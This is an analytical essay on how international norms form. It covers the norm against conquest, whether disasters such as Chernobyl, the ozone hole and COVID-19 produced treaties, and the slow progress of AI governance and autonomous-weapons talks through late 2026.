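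The 1928 pact still changed what a conqueror could expect to gain. Before it, a successful invader could usually get legal title to the land. Afterwards, other governments could cite the pact to refuse recognition indefinitely, as the United States did when Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. I would date the change in law to 1928, but not the change in behaviour.

### Small seizures and the survival of states

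Since 1945 states have mostly stopped trying to conquer other states outright. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) she reports that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945. Violent state death then became very rare, which she attributes to a norm against conquest. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months.

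*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that attempts to seize part of a state remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised, but the method changed. Before 1945, a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, states have more often seized a small area, preferably one with few people and no garrison, and hoped that the victim would not fight for it, which Altman calls a fait accompli. His 2026 book extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*.

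He concludes that the constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war, not on changing borders, and that conquest declined because war did. If he is right, the norm explains less of the decline in conquest than Fazal thinks. Hensel and Frederick, in *The Territorial Integrity Norm and Interstate Territorial Claims*, offer some evidence for her view. As the norm strengthened, states made fewer new territorial claims, and existing claims were less likely to end in conquest. But war was declining over much of the same period, so it is hard to separate the norm's effect from the effect of less war.

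Material value does not explain many of the small seizures either. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that people often seize territory to be seen seizing it, for instance because officers want to advance their careers. A norm that works by making conquest embarrassing would have little effect on officers whose colleagues admire conquest.

The norm has also changed how powerful states interfere with weaker ones. The United States replaced the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq but left their borders alone, although Fazal counts some American occupations, including these two, as violent state deaths. Governments have made exceptions to the norm for causes they support. When India took Goa from Portugal by force in December 1961, many former colonies regarded this as the end of colonial rule rather than a conquest, and a Soviet veto stopped the Security Council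 from calling for a withdrawal.

### The norm against conquest in late 2026

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022, after trying to take control of the whole country. In October 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 143 to 5 to reject the new annexations. Russia presented them as the free choice of the people living there, so it still claimed to respect a rule. But it has kept most of the land, and the peace negotiations have become a test of whether other governments will accept that.

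The American position has moved back and forth. Under a 28-point plan of November 2025, Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk would "be recognised as de facto Russian, including by the United States" (TRT World, *Ukraine to cede Donbass region to Russia*). A revised plan in December dropped the recognition and proposed freezing the front line instead (Vanguard, *Zelensky reveals US-Ukraine plan to end Russian war, key questions remain*, 2025). By October 2026 American negotiators were proposing a demilitarised zone in the Donbas, and Ukraine was still refusing to give up territory (Meduza, *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas*, 2026).

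In November, U.S. envoys reportedly suggested redrawing the internal borders of Donetsk and Luhansk so that Vladimir Putin could claim to control both regions while Ukraine kept the cities it still held, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. envoys propose redrawing Ukrainian oblast lines* (2026). Nobody would need to do this if open conquest were acceptable again. The negotiators are looking for a way to let Russia keep land without saying that it gained a right to it by force. It is doubtful that this protects the norm. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be tempted if Russia keeps parts of Ukraine, especially if the transfer wins international recognition.

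The United States used to be the most important defender of the norm against conquest, but President Donald Trump has threatened to take Greenland and the Panama Canal and has talked of annexing Canada. In *Cómo alienta Trump el revisionismo territorial*, former Israeli foreign minister Ben-Ami argues that these threats have normalized talk of changing borders and that other governments have noticed. He also describes how American troops captured Venezuela's president and Trump then spoke of making the country the 51st state. Ben-Ami concedes that none of this has yet added territory to the United States.

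Goettlich expects the rule against conquest to change form rather than disappear. The nineteenth-century version protected only some owners of territory, and a new version could do the same, for example by protecting great powers and their allies but not their weaker neighbours. Such a rule would be much worse for most states.

### How the three changes compare

| Norm | First proposed | Formal rule | Change in conduct | Taken for granted |
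|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slave trading | 1780s, as an organised campaign | 1807 in Britain, 1926 worldwide | 1850–67 in the Atlantic | By the early twentieth century |
| No colonial rule | 1920s, as a general demand | 1960 | 1947–75 | By the 1970s |
| No conquest | Nineteenth century in law, 1918–19 as a campaign | 1928 and 1945 | From the 1920s, with a collapse in 1931–45 | After 1945, now in doubt |

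The slave trade, colonial rule and conquest each became illegitimate after at least a decade of organised effort, and colonial rule after more than three decades, so none is a case of sudden change after long stability. Colonial rule comes closest, because most African colonies became independent within about ten years, but nationalists had been organising for decades by then.

How quickly states formally adopt a norm is a poor guide to how soon their behaviour changes. Governments negotiated the Kellogg–Briand Pact in little over a year, but several of its members were conquering their neighbours within a decade. The rules against the slave trade built up slowly, one treaty at a time, and behaviour changed about sixty years after the British Act. For colonial rule, behaviour hardly lagged behind formal adoption, since many of the empires' subjects were independent before the General Assembly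 voted.

Powerful states helped to change the norm in every case, but in different ways. Britain used its navy and its money to press other countries to give up the slave trade. The superpowers helped to end the European empires, partly out of rivalry with each other. The victors of 1945 enforced the rule against conquest on the countries they had defeated, but exempted the Soviet Union because nobody was willing to fight it.

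The changes also differ in who could reverse them. Abolition removed the planters and traders who would have lobbied for the Atlantic slave trade, and decolonisation created states with their own armies and votes. But any state with a weaker neighbour can still gain from taking land, so the norm against conquest depends more than the other two on powerful states being willing to defend it.

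## Which disasters and wars have led to new international rules?

Only a world war gave the rule against conquest any force. People who want new international rules in peacetime often hope for a warning shot, an event that makes a larger future danger vivid to governments and the public without being a global catastrophe itself. Such events only sometimes lead to new rules. The nuclear accident at Chernobyl in 1986 led to two treaties within five months, but the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima led to none.

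### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gave the standard explanation of why some shocks change policy. It drew on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon found that three things develop largely independently. Officials come to recognise a problem, perhaps because of a crash or an alarming statistic. Specialists work out solutions, often years before anyone else wants them. Politics shifts as governments change and public opinion moves. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics can coincide. Someone still has to connect them, usually a person who has been waiting with a proposal. The window closes when attention moves on or officials feel they have done enough.

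Kingdon was writing about one government. A treaty requires a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics to coincide in many governments at once, so international policy windows should be rarer.

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, applied Kingdon's account to warning shots in a study of past disasters. It concluded that a shock is more likely to produce an international agreement when five conditions hold:

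- an international body with the right expertise already exists;
- the cause is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the main governments' political interests are aligned;
- a solution is available.

### What victors do after major wars

A major war can change politics in a way that an accident cannot, because it decides which governments are left with power. In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry argues that the strongest winner often does better to limit its own power than to dominate the other states or withdraw. Domination takes a lot of resources, and the winner's lead will probably shrink as the others recover. Withdrawal would leave it little influence over what follows. If it instead agrees to use its power through shared institutions, weaker states are reassured that it will neither bully nor abandon them, and in return they accept an order that suits it. If the institutions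 last, the winner still benefits after its lead has gone. Ikenberry thinks democracies find this bargain easier because other governments can see how they make decisions and have more reason to trust their promises.

The bargain over the League of Nations failed in American domestic politics. Private groups in Britain and the United States had circulated plans for a league since 1915, and the Paris peace conference wrote the League's Covenant in early 1919. It took effect in January 1920, fourteen months after the armistice. But the US Senate twice refused to approve the peace treaty that contained the Covenant, so the United States, the strongest of the winners, never joined.

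American officials were drafting plans for a new international organisation by 1943, during the Second World War. The main Allies agreed on an outline in Washington in autumn 1944, and fifty governments signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, while Japan was still fighting. The American delegation included leading senators from both parties, and the Senate approved the Charter a month later by 89 votes to two. The UN kept much of the League of Nations' structure, including a council, an assembly and a court. Both organisations were formally adopted suddenly, after long preparation.

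Ikenberry's theory rests on only a few wars, and he puts more weight on the economic institutions and alliances that Western states built after 1945 than on the UN. Randall Schweller objected in a 2001 review that fear of the Soviet Union explains American restraint better than Ikenberry's bargain does. Schweller is probably right about the alliances, but governments designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in July 1944, before the Cold War. War can also change what governments want from narrower rules, as it did with the 1949 Geneva Conventions. A peacetime disaster makes a problem urgent but usually leaves governments with the same power and interests.

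### The Baruch Plan and the long route to nuclear controls

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, six weeks after governments had signed the UN Charter, which does not mention atomic weapons. In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the UN commission on atomic energy that June. His version added that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of violators. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland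 abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of these, Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. They attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is also in the review, think the Soviet government rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A fairer plan might also have failed, because Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme within weeks of Hiroshima. In Kingdon's terms, governments recognised the problem and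 had a detailed solution within ten months, but the politics were unfavourable.

States eventually accepted much weaker controls. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology, and in 1956 a conference of 81 states adopted the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency, which opened in 1957, inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons, but it does not own the mines or run the plants. Ireland first proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led within a year to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, nearly 24 years after Baruch's speech.

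The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, with a loose promise to negotiate disarmament, and barred the other members from acquiring any. The atomic bombings of 1945 had put international control on the agenda, but Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

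### Three nuclear accidents

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area, and American regulators tightened their rules on training and emergency planning. Other countries studied the accident but signed no treaty. The Option Space argues that this was partly because the accident, unlike Chernobyl, exposed no gap in international law.

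GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how American diplomats tried from 1981 to 1984 to persuade other countries to negotiate a global treaty on nuclear emergencies. Many governments thought a treaty would intrude on national regulation and preferred voluntary guidelines. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), the Nordic countries had already signed an agreement on emergency assistance with the IAEA in 1963, and the agency had circulated model agreements to its members in 1967.

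A reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, and the wind carried radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government did not notify the IAEA for two days, by which time workers at a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. On 21 May the agency's board called for two draft treaties, one on giving early notice of accidents and one on helping the countries affected. Experts from 62 states wrote both between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The treaty on early notice needed the consent of only three states and took effect on 27 October. The treaty on assistance followed in February 1987.

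The experts could work so fast because they already had two sets of voluntary guidelines, which the board had told them to build on. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) advised neighbouring states to report any release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". Article 1 of the treaty on early notice uses almost the same words. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covered who directs the helpers, who pays them and what legal protection they get, and the treaty on assistance deals with the same points. The accident led states to turn this advice into obligations. Asked what difference the treaty on early notice would have made in April, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told reporters that "there is a difference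 between guidelines and an obligation", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

A weakness of the obligation, which France and Italy pointed out at the time, is that the government responsible for a release decides whether it is significant enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied there had been an accident.

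After Chernobyl, Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed mandatory safety standards for reactors, with inspections to enforce them. The United States and other countries with nuclear industries replied that safety was a national responsibility and that a common standard would be only as strict as the least demanding country would accept. Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994. It sets general duties, and members review one another's reports instead of submitting to inspections.

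In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and about 160,000 people fled. The IAEA's board approved an action plan six months later, nearly as fast as the response to Chernobyl in 1986, but the plan was voluntary. Canada told the board that people would see it as "a timid response", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011).

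In December 2013 Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that plants, including old ones, would have to aim to avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Two-thirds of the members that voted agreed to hold a conference on it, but the conference decided by consensus. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that the members could not agree on the amendment and adopted a declaration of principles instead. Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* names Russia and the United States as opponents.

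The objection was largely about money. Bloomberg's *U.S. Said to Join Russia in Blocking Fukushima Safety Response* reports that the French operator was spending about $13 billion on extra safety features for 59 reactors, while American companies planned to spend about $3 billion on roughly 100. The European Union did adopt binding rules of its own. Its member states passed a stricter directive in July 2014, according to *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety* from Germany's environment ministry. So Fukushima led to binding rules only among governments that already had a way to make them together.

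### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising into the stratosphere and releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a treaty that provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists published measurements showing that ozone over Antarctica in early spring had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

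IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says that the discovery of the ozone hole spurred governments to agree on the Montreal Protocol. But Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Scientists established that CFCs were responsible only in March 1988, six months after the signing. The hole may still have alarmed politicians and the public, even though negotiators could not cite it as proof.

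It is also doubtful that solutions were ready. The Option Space says that the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable alternatives to CFCs, which turned it from an opponent of regulation into a supporter. But Benedick recalls that European governments, Japan and the Soviet Union insisted that alternatives did not exist or cost too much. These governments had industries to protect, so they may have exaggerated. In 1986, though, DuPont said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation made them worth producing, so the prospect of a treaty helped to create the solution. The Option Space also lists the fund for poorer countries among the tools that were ready, but governments did not agree to create it until 1990.

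The Montreal Protocol was easy to tighten, which made up for much of what negotiators did not know in 1987. In response to later evidence, governments expanded the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90 and replaced cuts with complete phase-outs.

### Pandemics

The respiratory disease SARS spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. In 2005, governments rewrote the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state and require them to report dangerous outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). Members had asked for a revision in 1995, so SARS accelerated work already under way. The Option Space counts SARS as a warning shot that led to no new binding treaty, which is true if revisions of existing rules are excluded.

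The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020. Its members agreed to negotiate a pandemic agreement in December 2021 and adopted one in May 2025, more than five years after the emergency began. The United States had left the talks by then. The members postponed the most contested part, on sharing samples of dangerous viruses and bacteria and the vaccines developed from them. The agreement could not open for signature until they had settled that part in an annex. Governments were quicker to amend the existing International Health Regulations. They adopted the amendments in June 2024, and these took effect for most states in September 2025.

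COVID-19 was far deadlier than Chernobyl, and the WHO was at least as well established as the IAEA, yet new international rules took longer to agree. *The Option Space* attributes this partly to the dispute between the United States and China over the origin of the virus. But disagreement over how much rich countries with drug companies should share with poor ones delayed the pandemic agreement most, and knowing the origin would not have settled that.

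### Testing the five conditions

The table applies the five conditions to these cases. Several entries are rough judgements.

| Shock | Existing body | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Main powers aligned | Solution ready | Binding global rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1945 | Only the new UN | Yes | Feared | No | On paper | None on international control until much later |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | None |
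| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not until 1988 | Mostly predicted | By 1987 | Partly | Protocol in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | On notice and aid, not on safety standards | Yes | Two treaties in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | None |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Partly | Amendments in 2024, agreement in 2025 |

The alignment of governments' interests is the factor that best matches whether new rules followed, but this is partly circular because the main evidence that their interests were aligned is that they reached an agreement. Using alignment to predict new rules would require judging governments' interests before the negotiations, for instance from what they would have to give up under each rule.

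Chernobyl is a better test, because governments proposed two kinds of rule through the same body, the IAEA, after the same accident and the same harm across borders. States quickly accepted a duty to warn one another, which requires little of them until something goes wrong. They refused mandatory standards and inspections, which would have cost their industries money straight away, and they refused similar proposals after Fukushima. A shock seems to make governments accept rules that place little burden on them, much as armies accepted the neutrality of medical staff in 1864. Ozone is a partial exception, since the Montreal Protocol imposed real costs on an industry before the proof was complete.

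Shocks outside the study raise more doubts about the conditions. The Titanic sank in April 1912, and governments signed the first international convention on safety at sea in January 1914, even though no permanent international body for shipping existed. Such a body therefore helps but is not essential. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. It took much of the text from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified by the day of the attacks. The attacks also led to stricter rules on protecting nuclear material, according to the Japan Economic Foundation, but governments did not adopt them until July 2005, and they took effect only in 2016. The nuclear rules took longer mostly because a treaty amendment has to wait for ratifications, whereas the Council can bind all UN members by a vote.

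The Option Space cannot establish which conditions matter. It examined four main cases, chosen partly because people who work on AI governance often mention them, and the author knew how each had ended. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so many different lists of conditions would fit four cases equally well. The paper acknowledges that the conditions overlap and calls the result a rough map, not a predictive model.

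The study's central claim about dates, that the treaties came five months after Chernobyl, is correct according to the IAEA's own records. It gets two less important dates wrong. The Soviet government gave its full account of the accident in late August 1986, four months after the explosion, not three. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties took effect in 1980, not 1969, about 31 years after the UN began work on it rather than 20. The second correction strengthens the study's argument that new legal arrangements take a long time without an existing body and text.

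The AI incidents of 2026 were not among the cases used to derive the five conditions, so they could be a fairer test if someone scores them against the conditions before governments decide how to respond.

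## How fast have international norms for AI formed so far?

Governments agreed on their first common principles for AI in May 2019, and by March 2024 every member of the United Nations had accepted some version of them. Binding rules have come much more slowly. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically about AI binds the United States or China, whose companies build nearly all of the most advanced systems. Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, but no treaty specifically limits these weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

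### Principles that nearly every government accepted

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles for AI in May 2019. Its 36 members and six other countries agreed that AI should be safe and respect human rights, that people should be able to understand and challenge its results, and that whoever builds or runs it should be accountable. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles taken from the OECD's. In November 2021 the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, adopted a much longer recommendation on the ethics of AI. The United States was not a member at the time.

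The UN General Assembly added two resolutions in 2024, adopting both without a vote. The United States proposed the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, which the Assembly adopted in March. China proposed the second, adopted in July, on helping poorer countries develop their own AI capacity. Each had more than 120 co-sponsors.

Common principles for AI spread from 42 governments to almost every government in two and a half years, whereas women's suffrage took nearly four decades from its first national adoption to reach a third of states. The AI principles spread so quickly partly because governments could accept them while changing little, so most had very low thresholds in Granovetter's model. China, for example, accepted UNESCO's recommendation, which opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance, while continuing to run one of the world's largest surveillance systems.

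### Summits with more signatures and less about safety

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models.

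*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how the AI summit series changed when it moved to Paris in February 2025. France renamed it the AI Action Summit and gave more time to unequal access, jobs and energy use. Yoshua Bengio, who had led an international scientific report on AI safety, presented it only at side events. The programme also gave companies no clear occasion to account for the promises they had made in Seoul. Sixty-two states, including China, signed the final declaration, as did the African Union and the EU. The United States and Britain refused, although Britain had started the series. India called the following summit, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

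The number of countries signing more than doubled between Bletchley and Paris, but the texts differed, so the increase cannot show how far any one norm spread, even though it would look like a norm cascade on a chart of adopters. The Paris declaration included safety as one item in a long list. People who worried about catastrophic risks thought it committed governments to very little, while others, who had found the earlier focus too narrow, welcomed the change.

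### Where binding law exists

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first international treaty on AI. It began preparatory work in 2019 and opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, the EU and Israel were among the ten parties that signed on the first day. The treaty requires parties to make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves out national defence, lets governments exempt national security, and lets each party choose how to apply it to private companies. It needs five ratifications to take effect and still lacked them a year after the signing ceremony.

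The strictest binding rules are the EU's own. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains how developers can comply. Developers of the most advanced models have to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
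- help with cyberattacks;
- loss of human control over the model;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Bruun and colleagues note that the major companies were each already looking at such risks in their own way. The code therefore turned existing practice into a common standard, much as Lieber had collected customs that armies already followed. By January 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed. Meta refused, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese company had signed. The European Commission had proposed delaying other parts of the act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developers of general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. As after the Fukushima accident, binding rules came from governments that already had a way to make rules jointly.

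At the UN, governments have created institutions but no rules. In September 2024 they agreed in principle, without a vote, to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue about governing it. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025, also without a vote, and appointed the panel's 40 members early in 2026. The panel can report on risks and benefits but not prescribe policies, and neither body may deal with military AI. The organisers scheduled the dialogue's first full meeting for July 2026 in Geneva.

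The American government turned against this work within about eighteen months of proposing the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. In September 2025 it told the Security Council that centralised control would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments, and it stayed away from the launch of the dialogue the next day. China, by contrast, proposed a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The United States had a new president by then, so the change is weak evidence of how Americans in general view the principles, but it does show that a government can drop a non-binding commitment with almost no consequences.

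| Agreement | Date | Who accepted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | May 2019 | 42 governments | None |
| UNESCO recommendation | November 2021 | 193 members | None |
| Bletchley declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| General Assembly resolutions | March and July 2024 | All members, without a vote | None |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | 10 parties on the first day | Binding on those that ratify, once five have |
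| Paris declaration | February 2025 | 62 states, the African Union and the EU | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | August 2025 | All members, without a vote | No power to make rules |

### Autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2025

Governments started talking about autonomous weapons well before they took up AI in general. In spring 2013 Christof Heyns, who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, asked every government to stop developing such weapons until there were international rules. Charities launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in the same few weeks. The members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held their first informal talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014 and handed the subject to a group of government experts in 2017.

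By 2019 the group had agreed on some general principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, because nobody can hold a machine accountable. The group got no further towards a treaty. The CCW decides by consensus, and when its 2021 review conference failed to open negotiations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority including Russia and the United States of holding the majority hostage.

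In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. The next month, the CCW's members asked the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by that date. This meant drafting the contents of an agreement before deciding whether it would be a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) criticized the decision as the lowest common denominator and said it would take up three more years.

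The group had only ten days of formal meetings a year. Its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and kept revising it as governments commented. Much of the argument was over single words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the text to cover only "lethal" weapons. Most others objected that a weapon's effect depends on how people use it, and that the word could exempt weapons that wound people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to exclude existing weapons such as guided missiles by counting a weapon as autonomous only if it can identify, select and engage targets. New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues see these as disputes about which weapons each government wants to exclude from any future rules.

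Governments also disagreed about whether the laws of war always require "meaningful human control" or whether it depends on the circumstances. The chair's compromise was "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states liked this wording but still disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that existing law already requires such control. The United States held that control and judgment are good ways to comply with the law but not legal requirements. If the American view is right, the phrase creates no duty until a binding treaty includes it.

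### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. In den Bosch summarised it at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). In that summary, the report describes which weapons it covers and restates that the laws of war apply to them. It requires human control and judgment, calls for governments to reduce risks at every stage of a weapon's life, and covers responsibility for what the weapon does. Weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war are prohibited, and the rest are subject to limits.

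Several parts of the draft were cut in the last week, which Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes to a few governments, including Russia and the United States. The final report no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covers only the laws of war, not international law as a whole, so it does little to address police use of such weapons. Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

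At the preparatory meeting, Austria said the result was well below its expectations, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human control in practice. But even after the cuts, the report includes points that governments had failed to agree on for a decade. American diplomats were especially pleased with the description of the weapons, which they said the group had long been unable to agree on. The ICRC had already called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The text also has some value that a stricter one would lack without Russia, the United States, China and India, which have all accepted it and are critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense.

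### How the consensus rule shaped the outcome in November

Support for negotiations grew quickly in the year before the CCW's review conference of November 2026. Forty-two members said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, though not necessarily a binding treaty. A year later 76 states supported negotiations, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128). During the conference, more than 95 countries spoke in favor of a treaty, according to campaigners cited by Anews.

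Seventy-six states are about 39 per cent of the world's total, and 95 are almost half. The norm has therefore passed the one-third mark at which Finnemore and Sikkink say norms can tip. It arguably passed that mark years earlier, because the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons have had very large majorities since 2023. In the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, 161 states voted in favour in 2024 and 156 in 2025, according to campaigners' counts. In October 2026 the committee approved a resolution in which, by the ICRC's account, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. The UN resolution on landmines had similar support in December 1996, a year before governments signed the ban.

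The main difference is that supporters of the landmine ban negotiated it outside the CCW. At the CCW's 2026 conference in Geneva, the consensus rule gave Russia a veto, which it used on the first day to object to the agenda. Russia also kept observers, including the EU, out of the room. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that delegates then had to negotiate informally to get around Russia's objections. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia had earlier accepted that year's rules of procedure only on condition that observers' participation was restricted. Procedural disputes also prevented the 2026 conference from reviewing how members carry out the CCW's existing rules, as it was supposed to.

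Russia says the laws of war are enough. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new limits, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It also called the CCW the best place to discuss the subject and said that using any other forum would be counterproductive. Keeping the discussion in the CCW benefits Russia, which can block agreement there.

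The United States was less obstructive but wanted much the same outcome. In September it asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about what each country already does. In November it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats cited in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* said that the Americans looked for a compromise, while the Russians did not act in good faith.

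Supporters of a treaty argued that more discussion would achieve nothing. Austria said another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the questions left open in September, and Panama suggested that if the group was just going to repeat itself, it should meet for no more than five days a year. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) formally proposed negotiations. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year, prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people and restricting the others.

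Several governments with large arms industries fell between these groups. Stanciuc, drawing on Politico, lists Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among those resisting binding rules, and says France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts and Germany a vaguer "international instrument". Antena 3, retelling a Guardian report, puts France and Germany among the opponents of binding law. France said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work on any compromise, which fits Stanciuc's version better. Antena 3 also counts China as supporting or open to a new protocol, but that is harder to interpret. China had abstained on the General Assembly's resolution in December 2025, and a government that expects Russia to block a treaty can support one without much risk.

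At about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the delegates announced an agreement. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and then recommend whether it should be binding. They must do this by consensus as well. Stanciuc reports that some supporters of a treaty softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, although Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of the year. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

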